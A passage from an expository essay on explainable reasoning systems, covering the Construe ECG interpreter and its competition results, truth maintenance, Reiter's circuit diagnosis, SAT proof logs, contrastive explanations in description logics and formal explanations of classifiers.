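Each interpretation in the example leads to just one other. In a real recording, a premature beat could belong to bigeminy, to trigeminy (a premature beat after every two normal ones) or to neither, so Construe has to develop several interpretations at once. These interpretations form a tree with I0 at its root.

In each round, Construe takes the K most promising partial interpretations and extends each by one step. Teijeiro and Félix set K to the largest number of hypotheses that any one kind of observation could support, so that every candidate can be explored. The default in Construe's published code is 12.

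Construe ranks interpretations first by the share of observations they cover, or explain, and then by how few hypotheses they use. Each interpretation's score is a pair of numbers, the uncovered share and the number of hypotheses, and lower is better. Suppose a strip has 12 observations. An interpretation that covers 10 of them with one hypothesis leaves 2/12 uncovered and scores (0.17, 1). Another that covers all 12 with three hypotheses scores (0, 3). The second ranks higher because Construe compares the number of hypotheses only when coverage is equal.

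An interpretation that covered all 12 with two hypotheses would score (0, 2) and be better still. But Construe stops as soon as it finds full coverage, so it returns the (0, 3) interpretation if it reaches that one first.

The interpreter has to take such shortcuts because the exact problem is too hard. Teijeiro and Félix define a solution as all the interpretations that cover everything, contain no mutually exclusive hypotheses about the same observation, and use as few hypotheses as possible. They prove that finding it is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case. Their proof starts from set covering, the problem of choosing the fewest sets from a collection that together contain every element, which was already known to be NP-hard. They turn each element into an observation and each set into a pattern, so a fast method for every interpretation problem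 would also give a fast method for every set-covering problem.

Teijeiro and Félix acknowledge that their ranking, which replaces the exact search, does not guarantee the best answer. A path from I9 to I0 can therefore show that an interpretation satisfies all the constraints, but not that no better one exists.

The ranking also does not account for how common a condition is. Construe checks only whether a hypothesis is consistent with the evidence, so a very rare arrhythmia starts with the same rank as a common one. Teijeiro and Félix expect that adding probabilities would produce better explanations and reduce computing time.

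### Three difficult strips

Atrial fibrillation is a common arrhythmia in which the muscle fibres of the atria contract erratically and the heart beats at irregular intervals. Most programs detect it from those intervals. In a pilot study of patients monitored at home, one strip had irregular intervals without atrial fibrillation, and Teijeiro and Félix argue that a detector based on intervals would misclassify it.

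Construe interprets the first five beats as a slow normal rhythm with a premature second beat, the next six as trigeminy, and the last as a premature beat with a different shape. Atrial fibrillation would need fewer hypotheses, but it would leave some small P waves unexplained, because the knowledge base rules out P waves during atrial fibrillation. Construe prefers the more complicated explanation because it accounts for them, just as (0, 3) ranked above (0.17, 1). A cardiologist can check this explanation by looking for the P waves, and will reject it if they turn out to be noise.

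In another strip, a standard detector marks two beats where there is only noise. Construe explains all the other marks with a single normal rhythm and leaves those two unexplained, because it is not forced to choose an explanation for every observation. The user can tell from an unexplained observation that nothing in the knowledge base fits it. For a completely unintelligible signal, the right answer could be I0, which explains nothing.

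A detector can also miss a beat, as in the third strip, where the signal suddenly weakens and the detector overlooks the eighth beat. The normal rhythm that explains the first seven implies when the next should come, and Construe can look there again with different constraints. In a more striking example from the 2020 paper, a standard detector found only the first of the premature beats in a strip of bigeminy. A classifier working from the detector's list of beats would report one premature beat followed by an abnormally slow rhythm. Construe conjectured bigeminy from that one premature beat and then found the others.

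Teijeiro and Félix chose these examples, and a program that discards unexpected beats and searches more closely for expected ones could also hide a real abnormality. They report that a simplified version detected QRS complexes significantly better than a leading detector, which is some evidence that the corrections help more often than they hurt.

### Accuracy against rivals

The best evidence that written knowledge can compete with learned classifiers comes from a test of beat labelling. In *Heartbeat classification using abstract features from the abductive interpretation of the ECG*, Teijeiro, Félix and colleagues used Construe to describe each beat, grouped similar beats, and labelled the groups using hand-written rules. They tested the method on the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, a standard collection of 48 half-hour recordings from 47 patients in which at least two cardiologists had labelled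 every beat.

The test concerns ectopic beats, which start in the wrong part of the heart. Ventricular ones start in the ventricles and supraventricular ones start above them. For each kind, sensitivity is the percentage of such beats that a method finds, and precision is the percentage of its detections that are right. The rival methods, by Llamedo, Kiranyaz, Ince and their co-workers, are either automatic or assisted, meaning that an expert has to help with each new patient. These are the results on the whole database:

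| Method | Ventricular: sensitivity | Ventricular: precision | Supraventricular: sensitivity | Supraventricular: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construe with rules, automatic | 92.8 | 92.2 | 85.1 | 84.5 |
| Llamedo, automatic | 80 | 82 | 76 | 43 |
| Llamedo, assisted | 90 | 97 | 89 | 88 |
| Kiranyaz, assisted | 93.9 | 90.6 | 60.3 | 63.5 |
| Ince, assisted | 84.6 | 87.4 | 63.5 | 53.7 |

Construe clearly outperforms the competing automatic method, and only Llamedo's assisted method does better on most measures. The biggest difference is in supraventricular beats. These are hard to tell from normal beats by shape alone, so a program that also describes the rhythm has an advantage. On a subset of the database with results for three competing automatic methods, Construe's precision for these beats was 84.0%, compared with 36% to 46% for the others.

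The comparison is slightly uneven because, according to Teijeiro and colleagues, many published methods count 245 of the database's beats as normal when the standard classes them as supraventricular. But those are only 8% of the supraventricular beats, too few to explain a gap of about 40 points.

### The PhysioNet competition

PhysioNet, an online archive of medical signals, and the Computing in Cardiology conference run a yearly competition. In 2017 the task was to sort short ECGs into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, other rhythm and noise. Clifford, Liu and colleagues describe the data in *AF Classification from a Short Single Lead ECG Recording* as 12,186 recordings, each 9 to 61 seconds long, that owners of a handheld device made of themselves. The organisers published 8,528 for training and kept 3,658 hidden for the test. They scored the 75 teams by their average F1 over the three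 classes other than noise. F1 combines sensitivity and precision into one number between 0 and 1.

The team using Construe scored 0.83 and shared first place with three other teams, because the organisers rounded scores to two decimals. The unrounded scores were 0.831 for Construe's team and 0.829, 0.826 and 0.825 for the others. According to PhysioNet's *AF Classification from a Short Single Lead ECG Recording* (2017), one of the other winners used a random forest (a method that averages many decision trees) and another combined expert features with deep neural networks. Teijeiro and Félix describe Construe's score as the best in the competition and say it outperformed deep learning and random forests. Its lead over the two teams using those methods was 0.005 and 0.006, so "matched" would be a better word than "outperformed".

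Construe was only one part of the winning entry. In *Arrhythmia Classification from the Abductive Interpretation of Short Single-Lead ECG Records*, Teijeiro, García and colleagues (2017) turned Construe's interpretation of each recording into 79 numerical features, such as the typical interval between beats. They gave these to XGBoost, a program that learns a large set of decision trees. A recurrent neural network processed the features of each beat in order, one beat at a time. Another learned classifier then combined the two results into a label.

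The team considered using written rules for this last part but found that they were not competitive with the learned models, even after working out some of the criteria behind the experts' labels. One reason is that the organisers had never defined "other rhythm", so the team had no agreed definition to turn into a rule.

This limits what Construe's record can justify. Suppose the entry labels a recording "other". A doctor can trace the path back to I0 to see why Construe measured a wide QRS complex in a regular rhythm. But the label came from neural networks and decision trees that combined this measurement with many others, using far too many learned parameters for a person to follow. The doctor could therefore check the description of the ECG and still not know why it led to that label. The most accurate result of the competition would be even harder to follow, because the organisers reached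 0.868 with a weighted vote of 45 entries.

The readable features did help in auditing the training data. Teijeiro, García and colleagues (2018), in *Abductive reasoning as the basis to reproduce expert criteria*, compared the features across the four classes and found, for instance, that experts usually labelled recordings with QRS complexes wider than 110 milliseconds "other". They also found exceptions, such as a recording labelled normal that contained ventricular beats. They changed 197 training labels for the competition and 747 for a follow-up round, in which they scored 0.85 with a simpler model.

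The new labels may not all have been more correct than the old ones. Teijeiro and colleagues say they relied partly on intuition, guided by published statistics on how the labels in the hidden test had changed. Experts did not provide a firm standard either. When Clifford and colleagues had up to eight experts independently relabel the 1,129 most contested test recordings, agreement among the experts was only 0.245 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

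By 2025 the competition had moved from naming rhythms to screening for a disease. Computing in Cardiology's *The George B. Moody PhysioNet/CinC Challenge* (2025) asks for programs that identify possible cases of Chagas disease, a parasitic infection that can damage the heart, from standard 12-lead ECGs. The programs are meant to prioritize patients for confirmatory tests. An explanation matters more for the patients they pass over, who may never get a test that could reveal the mistake, than for the patients they select, whose test will show whether the program was right.

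### Why not the other diagnosis?

Teijeiro and Félix's second claim about interpretability is that Construe can show why it rejected or neglected a hypothesis. A user can follow the branches of the tree that lead away from the chosen path and see, for example, that an abandoned hypothesis violated a constraint or covered fewer observations.

The reason "The QRS complex came 300 milliseconds after the P wave, and the limit is 210" combines a claim about this patient's heart with a medical rule, and a cardiologist can dispute either. "Lower coverage" reflects the search as much as the heart. It depends on which observations the beat detector supplied, which patterns somebody had written, and how far Construe had developed the hypothesis before it found a complete interpretation elsewhere. If an engineer adds a new pattern to the knowledge base, a hypothesis that used to win may lose on coverage,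 although nothing about the patient has changed.

Sometimes a doctor who wants to know why Construe didn't make a particular diagnosis will find no branch to inspect, because Construe never considered it. For the 2018 follow-up, Teijeiro and colleagues changed the search to favour normal rhythms. If beats come at regular intervals and at a rate of 50 to 110 per minute, Construe treats that part of the signal as fully explained and explores no other rhythm. They had good reason to do this, since noise and real ectopic beats often look the same in a recording from a single pair of electrodes. But they concede that the change could hide important abnormalities, such as an extra beat between two normal ones.

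Practical limits on the search have a similar effect. By default, the published program prunes the tree after 20 seconds without progress, and the user can set a time limit for each fragment. The speed of the computer may therefore affect which hypotheses the program explores.

The tree is also less accessible than the claim suggests. The code comes with a viewer where the user can click on any node to see the interpretation at that point, but the documentation describes it as a way to illustrate the method on short fragments, "not as a production tool". The command for processing whole recordings produces a file of annotations, which contains the conclusions but not the search.

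Other research groups have used Construe on tens of thousands of ECGs in genetic studies, which is good evidence that it works outside the laboratory that built it. However, they used it to measure the signals and did not need its explanations. The framework paper suggests that the abandoned branches can help engineers refine the knowledge base, and the 2020 paper calls explainability a key advantage for gaining experts' trust. Neither paper reports a test in which cardiologists used the explanations, so neither provides evidence that a doctor would follow the tree, trust the program more because of it, or catch the program's mistakes.

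The record also depends more on learned components than the patterns suggest. In the version that Teijeiro and colleagues used in 2018, Construe locates P waves with a one-class support vector machine, a classifier trained on examples of a single class. Its score measures how much a piece of signal looks like a P wave. In a case like the false atrial fibrillation, where the diagnosis depends on a few small P waves, the path would end at such a score. The doctor can still examine the electrocardiogram trace, whereas the refused loan applicant had nothing comparable to examine.

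Everything above the P waves depends on knowledge people have to write by hand. Teijeiro and Félix call this an important limitation and hope that machine learning will eventually adjust the constraints to each patient and discover new patterns. Until then, a justification is only as reliable as the handbook values it uses, and some of those are conventions. Construe's knowledge base classes a regular rhythm below 60 beats per minute as bradycardia, an abnormally slow rhythm. The experts who labelled the PhysioNet training data seem to have used a limit of about 50. For a patient with a regular pulse of 55, Construe could give a complete and valid justification for "bradycardia", but those experts would probably call the recording normal. Construe's record would at least include the interval between beats and the limit it applied, so a doctor could see that the disagreement was about the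 threshold rather than the signal.

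## Theory: what a record of reasoning proves, and how it explains a rejection

A derivation leads from premises to a conclusion in steps. It is sound if no step can lead from true statements to a false one. As Iser (2024) states in *Automated Explanation Selection for Scientific Discovery*, soundness guarantees that the conclusion is true if the premises are. The derivation does not guarantee that the premises are true. Construe's diagnosis of bradycardia, for example, could be wrong if its threshold was wrong.

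If the steps are sound and the conclusion is false, at least one premise must be false. Logic alone cannot show which one, so when MYCIN made its mistake about steroids, the doctor had three premises to check. A true conclusion does not show that the premises are true. A lender might refuse an applicant after mistaking a stranger's debts for hers, and the refusal would still be correct if her own debts were just as high.

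In ordinary deduction, new premises never cancel an old conclusion. Decision systems often need to cancel conclusions, because they rely on assumptions such as "the applicant has no guarantor, since the file lists none". If a guarantor later signs, the system must withdraw any refusal that rested on that assumption. It can do this cleanly only if it has recorded which conclusions rest on which assumptions.

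### Dependency records

Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system of 1979 keeps such a record. A separate program, the problem solver, draws the inferences, and for each one the truth maintenance system stores the conclusion and the statements that led to it. It marks every statement "in" if the program currently believes it and "out" if it does not. "Out" does not mean "false", because the program may believe neither a statement nor its opposite.

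In the loan example, "no guarantor" is in as long as "guarantor on file" is out, and the refusal depends on "no guarantor". When a clerk enters a guarantor, the system follows the links and marks both "no guarantor" and the refusal as out. It does not have to repeat the checks on income and debt. Doyle (1983) later called "reason maintenance" a less deceptive name for such systems. The name is also more accurate, since they keep track of reasons but cannot check what is true.

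Doyle's system holds one consistent set of beliefs at a time, which is awkward for diagnosis, where a program needs to compare several incompatible hypotheses. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) proposed a version that instead labels each statement with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. This allows the same database to contain contradictory statements.

The system also stores every combination of assumptions that has led to a contradiction, which de Kleer calls a nogood set. He shows why it stores them with an artificial puzzle. Three variables x, y and z can each be 0 or 1. For each, the program must compute an enormous number, the factorial of 100,000 plus the variable's value. The results for x and y must differ, as must those for y and z.

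Trying all eight combinations from scratch takes 24 of these slow computations. Ordinary backtracking, which returns to the latest choice after every failure, takes 14. If the program finds that x = 0 and y = 0 give the same result, that result doesn't depend on z, so the program stores {x = 0, y = 0} and never tries that pair again with another z. If it also keeps the results it has computed, it needs only six computations, one for each value of each variable.

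Four nogood sets, each with two assumptions, are enough to reject all six combinations that fail. They also explain the failures better than a list of failed combinations would, because each set contains only the values that caused a failure. An entry such as "x = 0, y = 0, z = 1 failed" doesn't show which of the three values were responsible.

The labels can become very large, because every additional assumption doubles the number of possible combinations. De Kleer recommends the method for tasks where a program must explore a reasonable share of the possible solutions anyway. If a program needs only one answer, the labels may take more work to compute than they save.

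### Diagnosing a circuit

Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, contrasts two ways of diagnosing a fault. One relies on experts' rules of thumb, and MYCIN is his example. The other starts from a description of how a device should work and an observation that conflicts with it, and needs no rules about which parts usually fail.

The standard example is a circuit with three multipliers (M1, M2 and M3) and two adders (A1 and A2). De Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, give it the inputs 3, 2, 2, 3 and 3. If every component works, the values are:

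| Component | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | first input × third input = 3 × 2 | X = 6 |
| M2 | second input × fourth input = 2 × 3 | Y = 6 |
| M3 | third input × fifth input = 2 × 3 | Z = 6 |
| A1 | X + Y | F = 12 |
| A2 | Y + Z | G = 12 |

An engineer measures F = 10 and G = 12, so something is broken. Each of the five components either works or doesn't, which gives 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 candidates, including the one in which everything works.

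Both theories narrow these down using conflict sets. A conflict set is a set of components that cannot all be working, given the measurements. If M1, M2 and A1 all work, F must be 12, but it is 10. At least one of the three is broken, so {M1, M2, A1} is one conflict set.

The second conflict set comes from the output that looks correct. Suppose that M1 and A1 work. Then X is 6, and since F is 10, Y must be 10 − 6 = 4. If M3 and A2 also work, Z is 6 and G should be 4 + 6 = 10, but it is 12, so {M1, M3, A1, A2} is a conflict set. This argument uses A1 backwards, inferring an input from its output. No real adder can run that way, but the equation F = X + Y holds if A1 works, so we can solve it for Y.

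Reiter defines a diagnosis as a minimal set of components whose failure, with all other components normal, is consistent with the device description and the observations. He proves that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets. A hitting set contains at least one member of every set in a collection, and it is minimal if removing any member stops it from being a hitting set.

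The proof's central idea is that a candidate must hit every conflict set, because the members of a conflict set cannot all be working. A candidate that does so is consistent, because the components it assumes to be working contain no conflict.

M1 and A1 appear in both conflict sets, so either of them is a diagnosis by itself. Without them, only M2 can hit the first set, and it needs M3 or A2 to hit the second. That gives four diagnoses:

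| Diagnosis | What would produce the measurements |
|---|---|
| {M1} | M1 outputs 4 instead of 6 |
| {A1} | A1 outputs 10 instead of 12 |
| {M2, M3} | M2 outputs 4 and M3 outputs 8 |
| {M2, A2} | M2 outputs 4, and A2 adds 4 and 6 to get 12 |

These conclusions are abductive, since any of the four could explain what the engineer measured. But the only conjecture in each is that the other components work. Reiter proves that the faults in the suspected components follow from that assumption by deduction. For {M2, M3}, if M1, A1 and A2 work, then Y must be 4 and Z must be 8. M2 and M3 should both produce 6, so both are faulty.

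### Why "only M2 is broken" fails

M2 cannot be the only faulty component, though an engineer might well suspect it first because it feeds the adder whose output is wrong. If only M2 were broken, the other four components would work. M1 and A1 would then make Y equal to 4, M3 would make Z equal to 6, and A2 would output 10, but the measured value is 12. M2 is in the first conflict set but not the second. The engineer can check this by hand without trusting the program that found it.

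The two conflict sets between them explain every candidate that the measurements refute:

| Refuted candidate | Conflict set it leaves untouched |
|---|---|
| nothing broken | both |
| only M2 | {M1, M3, A1, A2} |
| only M3 | {M1, M2, A1} |
| only A2 | {M1, M2, A1} |
| M3 and A2 | {M1, M2, A1} |

The remaining 27 candidates are consistent with the measurements. Four are the diagnoses, and the other 23 each contain a diagnosis plus further components. Reiter excludes these 23 by a principle of parsimony, under which a diagnosis assumes no more faults than necessary. But M1 and A1 could both be broken, and an engineer who replaces only M1 may discover the fault in A1 after putting the circuit back into service. A good record would therefore separate refuted candidates from those excluded for parsimony. Construe's tree of abandoned hypotheses also mixes the two.

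Logic doesn't rank the four diagnoses either. If each component fails independently with a probability of 1%, a particular single fault is 99 times as likely as a particular double fault before any measurements. De Kleer and Williams use such probabilities to choose the next measurement. Here they would measure X, because it separates the two most likely diagnoses. If X is 4, M1 is broken. If X is 6, that rules out {M1} and leaves the other three diagnoses. Any other value means that M1 and at least one other component are broken.

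Their program, the General Diagnostic Engine, never eliminates a candidate by mistake, even if its inference procedure misses some contradictions. Missed contradictions only cause it to find fewer conflict sets and eliminate fewer candidates. Construe's shortcuts, by contrast, can leave a correct rhythm unexplored.

This holds only if the description of the circuit is right. Suppose a damaged wire between M2 and A1 delivers a 4 when M2 sends a 6, while the wire from M2 to A2 is fine. F is then 10 and G is 12, as measured, and all five components work. Every rejection in the table above still follows from the description, but the rejection of "nothing broken" is wrong about the components, because the description assumes that wires carry values unchanged. De Kleer and Williams allow a modeller to list connections among the things that can fail, but the modeller has to think of doing so. They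 also assume that measurements do not disturb the device and that no component fails intermittently.

### Proving that no candidate is left

Reiter also published a procedure for finding all diagnoses, with an argument for its correctness. It uses a theorem prover to find one conflict set at a time and builds a tree of possible hitting sets, starting with the smallest. In an example with a small adding circuit, it needed only two of the 12 conflict sets. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson later found that the procedure can miss diagnoses, and they published a corrected version with a proof.

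Such an error is hard for users to notice. Each diagnosis on the list is correct, so checking them one by one doesn't reveal that another is missing. Users need a proof that no other diagnosis exists.

For the multiplier circuit, such a proof takes four steps. If there were a fifth diagnosis, it could not contain any of the other four, because then it would not be minimal.

1. It does not contain M1 or A1, since each is a diagnosis by itself.
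2. It must hit {M1, M2, A1}, so it contains M2.
3. It does not contain M3 or A2, since either of them together with M2 is a diagnosis.
4. It must hit {M1, M3, A1, A2}, but the earlier steps exclude all four members.

This is a contradiction, so the list is complete. If the procedure had missed {M2, A2}, step 3 would not exclude A2, and the attempted proof would lead to the missing diagnosis.

Computer scientists would call this a proof of unsatisfiability. The conditions on a fifth diagnosis form a list of clauses, and no assignment of true and false satisfies all of them. Programs called SAT solvers search for an assignment that satisfies every clause in a list. According to Iser, engineers and researchers use them for hardware and software verification, planning and cryptanalysis.

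When a solver finds a solution, its users can check it by putting the values into the clauses and seeing whether every clause holds. If the solver answers that there is no solution, they have no values to test. Modern solvers therefore write a proof log, a file of inference steps that another program, called the checker, can verify.

### Checking a proof log by hand

A very small example has two variables, a and b, and four clauses. Each clause rejects exactly one of the four possible assignments:

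| Clause | Assignment it rejects |
|---|---|
| 1: a or b | a false, b false |
| 2: a or not-b | a false, b true |
| 3: not-a or b | a true, b false |
| 4: not-a or not-b | a true, b true |

Together they have no solution. A complete proof log for this has two lines:

1. a
2. the empty clause

The first line is a new clause that must hold if the solver is correct. The empty clause cannot be true, so deriving it means that the original clauses contradict each other.

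The checker tests a new clause by assuming that it is false and following the forced consequences. For line 1, it assumes that a is false. Clause 1 then forces b to be true, while clause 2 forces b to be false. This is impossible, so a must be true, and the checker adds line 1 to the clauses it may use. For line 2, there is nothing to assume. Line 1 makes a true, clause 3 then forces b to be true, and clause 4 forces b to be false. This is a contradiction, so the checker accepts the proof.

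The checker would reject a log that contained only the second line, even though the conclusion is correct, because the log does not justify it. The four original clauses alone do not force any value, so the checker cannot take a first step. If someone deleted clause 4 from the problem, the checker would also reject the two-line log, correctly, because setting both variables to true would then be a solution.

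Line 1 rules out two assignments at once, much as de Kleer's nogood sets do. The most popular kind of solver uses a method called conflict-driven clause learning, which works this way throughout. Whenever a series of choices ends in a contradiction, the solver learns a new clause that prevents the same contradiction from recurring and writes that clause to the log.

Of the four questions about a decision, the log shows whether the conclusion follows from the premises but gives only a partial account of the steps the program took. For example, it does not explain why the solver tried one variable before another. The checker doesn't need that information, and would accept the same two lines from a different solver or from a person working by hand. A correct checker will reject a false answer even if the solver is full of bugs. Checkers are also simple enough to verify formally, which Iser gives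 as a reason for trusting solvers in high-risk applications.

An unsatisfiable core is a subset of the clauses that has no solution on its own. If the problem had 1,000 more clauses about other variables, the four above would still be a core, and a minimal one, since removing any of them would make the other three satisfiable. Conflict sets are closely related. {M1, M2, A1} lists the assumptions of the form "this component works" that contradict the measurements, and leaves out those about M3 and A2 because the contradiction doesn't need them. The relation between conflicts and diagnoses has a counterpart in classifiers, a relation between two kinds of explanation that *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) traces back to Reiter.

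### Richer proofs and longer ones

SAT solvers commonly write their logs in a format called DRAT, in which each line adds a clause or deletes one that the solver no longer needs. The two-line proof is already a valid DRAT log. The format also allows a solver to add a clause that does not follow from the earlier ones, provided the checker can confirm that adding it cannot make a solvable problem unsolvable. This lets a solver introduce a new variable as an abbreviation, for instance, or exclude solutions that are mirror images of others. Iser notes that such steps can help solvers avoid some very long proofs. These steps also make a log harder to read, because a reader can no longer assume that each new clause follows from the earlier ones.

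Counting arguments can become very long when written in clauses. Suppose five applicants each need their own interview slot and there are only four slots. This is obviously impossible, but a proof in ordinary clauses becomes exponentially longer as the numbers of applicants and slots grow. VeriPB, another proof format with its own checker, uses inequalities between sums of zeros and ones, so its proof can be the same argument a person would give. Adding up the applicants' requirements gives at least five bookings, and adding up the slots' limits gives at most four, which is a contradiction.

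SMT solvers combine this kind of logic with subjects such as arithmetic, and some also produce proofs. They could work with the multiplier circuit directly, using equations such as F = X + Y. A checker for their proofs has to verify arithmetic steps as well as logical ones, so it needs more rules than a checker for plain clauses.

Checking time grows only polynomially with the length of the log, but the log can be enormous. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, some problems have no short proof of unsatisfiability in any format that a program can check efficiently. Iser is still optimistic about practice, because the length of a proof tends to match the time the solver took to find it, so a checker can usually handle any proof that a solver can produce.

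The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem gives an idea of the sizes involved. It asks whether one can colour the whole numbers from 1 to n red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. The numbers 3, 4 and 5 are one such triple, since 9 + 16 = 25. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a SAT solver to show that such a colouring exists for every n up to 7,824 but for no larger n.

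A sceptic can check the first half of the result by going through the triples in a given colouring. The proof of the second half took up almost 200 terabytes. A person reading 1,000 characters a minute without stopping would need about 380,000 years to finish it, so a program checked it.

But a person can read the premises of this proof. Each triple contributes two clauses, one that prevents all three numbers from being red and one that prevents all three from being blue. A short program generates the clauses, and a mathematician can inspect it in a few minutes. She has to do this because the checker establishes only that the clauses have no solution, not that they express the question about coloured numbers. Even after she has evaluated the premises and the checker has verified the steps, she doesn't learn what is special about 7,825.

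### Why Alice and not Bob?

A short proof can also fail to explain what someone wants to know. This often happens with rejections, because a rejected person tends to compare herself with somebody who succeeded. Researchers have recently studied such comparisons in description logics, a family of formal languages for describing individuals, the classes they belong to and the relations between them. Large medical knowledge bases such as SNOMED CT use description logics.

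Koopmann, Mahmood and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Tell the Difference?*, use the example of a hiring process with these rules:

- A qualified person who has published in a journal gets an interview.
- A person who leads a group or has funding is qualified.
- A postdoc cannot lead a group.

Alice has published in the journal AIJ, leads a group and has funding. Bob is a postdoc and has published at AAAI, which the knowledge base does not list as a journal. It follows that Alice gets an interview, but not that Bob does.

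Description logics can already explain why Alice got an interview by giving a minimal set of statements that implies it, such as that she published in a journal and leads a group. To explain why Bob didn't get one, a program looks for missing facts that would have changed the result, such as that he has funding and that AAAI counts as a journal. Both explanations are correct, but they cite different conditions. Bob learns that Alice leads a group and that he lacks funding, and he may wonder whether he would have needed both.

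Koopmann and colleagues therefore look for a single pattern that fits Alice completely and Bob in part. The pattern here has three parts: the person has published somewhere, that place is a journal, and the person has funding. Both candidates have published, but only Alice's publication is in a journal and only she has funding. If Bob's publication were in a journal and he had funding, he would also get an interview.

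Sometimes the missing parts contradict the knowledge base. Suppose funding no longer counts and only group leaders are qualified. Bob would have to lead a group, but postdocs can't. The explanation then includes the conflicting fact that Bob is a postdoc. This may be more useful to him than a list of missing achievements, since he learns that he cannot meet the condition in his present job.

The knowledge base implies neither that Bob will get an interview nor that he won't. Like the loan rules, it could justify a rejection only with the further premise that nobody gets an interview except in the ways it describes.

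### Choosing among correct explanations

A pair of candidates usually has many contrastive explanations, and Koopmann and colleagues propose ranking these by the smallest difference, the fewest contradictions with known facts, or the most in common between the candidates. These criteria can conflict. In the hiring example, the explanation about funding contradicts nothing, while one about leading a group includes more that the candidates have in common but contradicts the fact that Bob is a postdoc.

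Formal criteria can also favour an empty explanation. "Alice gets an interview and Bob doesn't" meets the basic definition, and no explanation has a smaller difference. Koopmann and colleagues can exclude it by allowing only facts that somebody entered explicitly, but that restriction can produce a misleading explanation. Suppose all professors are qualified, and a qualified person with a nomination gets a job offer. Alice is a professor with a nomination. The knowledge base lists Bob as qualified, without giving a reason. Using only the entered facts, the program can explain that Alice is a professor with a nomination, while Bob has neither a professorship nor a nomination. Bob might conclude that he needs a professorship. If the program may also use what the facts imply, it can find that both are qualified and Bob lacks only the nomination.

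Every fact in the misleading explanation is true, and a checker could confirm that those facts suffice for Alice's offer, but the explanation still leads Bob to pursue the wrong goal.

*Rethinking Explanations*, by Mahmood, Sharma and colleagues (2026), explains a rejection by starting from the explanation of a successful case. In their example, a company hires qualified experts in AI, and a person counts as an expert if she publishes or works in the field. Alice got the job because she publishes in machine learning. Bob could qualify either way, but the comparison with Alice makes publishing the more natural one to mention. Mahmood and colleagues also cover comparisons between classes, as when Bob asks why the knowledge base classifies him as a theorist instead of an AI expert. They object that existing methods show the reasoning steps without considering what the person asking already knows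 or wants to find out.

Finding the best explanation can take a lot of computation. In a simple description logic, a program can check in polynomial time that no part of the difference is superfluous. Checking that no other explanation has a difference with fewer facts is much harder (coNP-complete). Koopmann and colleagues prove that both tasks can take exponential time in more expressive logics. A system that has to answer many people quickly may therefore give them a correct explanation without checking whether a simpler one exists.

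### When a checkable record is also intelligible

According to the social science research Iser draws on, people prefer short explanations and ones that apply to many situations, and they usually have a contrast in mind even when they don't mention it. Iser suggests turning such preferences into optimisation problems, so that a solver can pick a suitable explanation from an exponential number of correct ones. This is a sensible way to narrow the choice, but brevity alone is not enough, because the shortest explanation of Bob's rejection is empty. Experiments would be needed to find out whether people understand the chosen explanation.

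A checkable record is easiest to understand in a case like the circuit, where each conflict set has three or four members, the steps are additions and multiplications, and the answer to "why not just M2?" uses the same components that the engineer asked about. Few real problems are this small. For larger ones, the most promising arrangement is to have a checker verify the full log while a person examines the premises in the core. A lender with thousands of rules could then give an applicant the few rules and facts that were enough to refuse her, without making her follow the program's search.

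This works best when the person refused can evaluate every premise in the core. The applicant refused under the two loan rules can use documents to dispute the facts about her debt and her guarantor. But the core also contains the premise that the lender approves loans in no other case, and she would need the lender's complete rulebook to evaluate that premise.

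## Theory: what can be proved about a classifier's reasons

A trained classifier is a fixed mathematical function, although it has no written rules for an applicant to inspect. Engineers can write that function as a list of constraints and give it to a solver. The solver can then prove which facts about an applicant were enough to produce her label, even if the classifier is too complicated for a person to follow.

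### Asking a solver about a classifier

The basic question is whether any input that shares certain values with the applicant gets a different label. For the applicant with high income, high debt and no guarantor, we might check whether the classifier approves anyone with high debt and no guarantor. If the solver finds such a person, anyone with access to the classifier can confirm the result with one run. If no such person exists, high debt and the lack of a guarantor guarantee a refusal, and a SAT solver can produce a proof log to support this.

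The constraints depend on the kind of model. A decision tree tests one feature at a time and follows the branch that matches the result until it reaches a label. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) represents each path through such a tree as a set of linear constraints. An ensemble such as XGBoost adds up scores from many trees. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) encodes the paths of these trees as clauses, with the scores as weights. A solver that maximises total weight can then search for an input for which another label scores highest.

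They also encode small neural networks. Each unit computes a weighted sum and outputs the sum if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. A yes-or-no variable for each unit records which case applies, and within each case the arithmetic is linear.

### Two kinds of explanation

Suppose a classifier κ has m inputs and gives the label c to an applicant with the values v<sub>1</sub> to v<sub>m</sub>. A set S of inputs is sufficient if κ also gives the label c to every possible input vector x with x<sub>i</sub> = v<sub>i</sub> for all i in S. A sufficient reason is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if we remove any member.

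A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features such that changing only their values can change the applicant's label.

Both ideas have other names in the literature. In *Why this and not that?*, Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025) list "PI-explanation" and "abductive explanation" as alternatives to "sufficient reason", and "necessary reason" as an alternative to "contrastive explanation". They also note that Barceló and co-workers, who study how hard such explanations are to compute, don't require a sufficient reason to be minimal.

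Suppose the lender's classifier has learned to give exactly the labels that the two loan rules give. A simple deletion algorithm finds a sufficient reason for the refusal. It starts with all the applicant's values fixed and frees them one at a time. After freeing each value, it uses the solver to check whether any possible applicant with the remaining fixed values would be approved. If so, it fixes that value again; otherwise it leaves the value free.

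| Input freed | Values still fixed | Can anyone with these values get approved? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | high debt, no guarantor | No | Income stays free |
| Debt | no guarantor | Yes, with high income and low debt | Fix debt again |
| Guarantor | high debt | Yes, with a guarantor | Fix guarantor again |

The sufficient reason is therefore {high debt, no guarantor}. One pass is enough because freeing more inputs can only add counterexamples, so an input that must stay fixed at one step must also stay fixed at every later step. With m inputs, the algorithm makes m checks.

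The rule system's record of the same refusal also included "income high? Yes". The system did run that check, but the answer didn't affect the outcome, because the lender would have refused her with a low income too.

The two contrastive explanations are {debt} and {guarantor}, since changing either one would get her approved. A similar algorithm finds one of them by starting with every input free and fixing as many as it can while approval remains possible.

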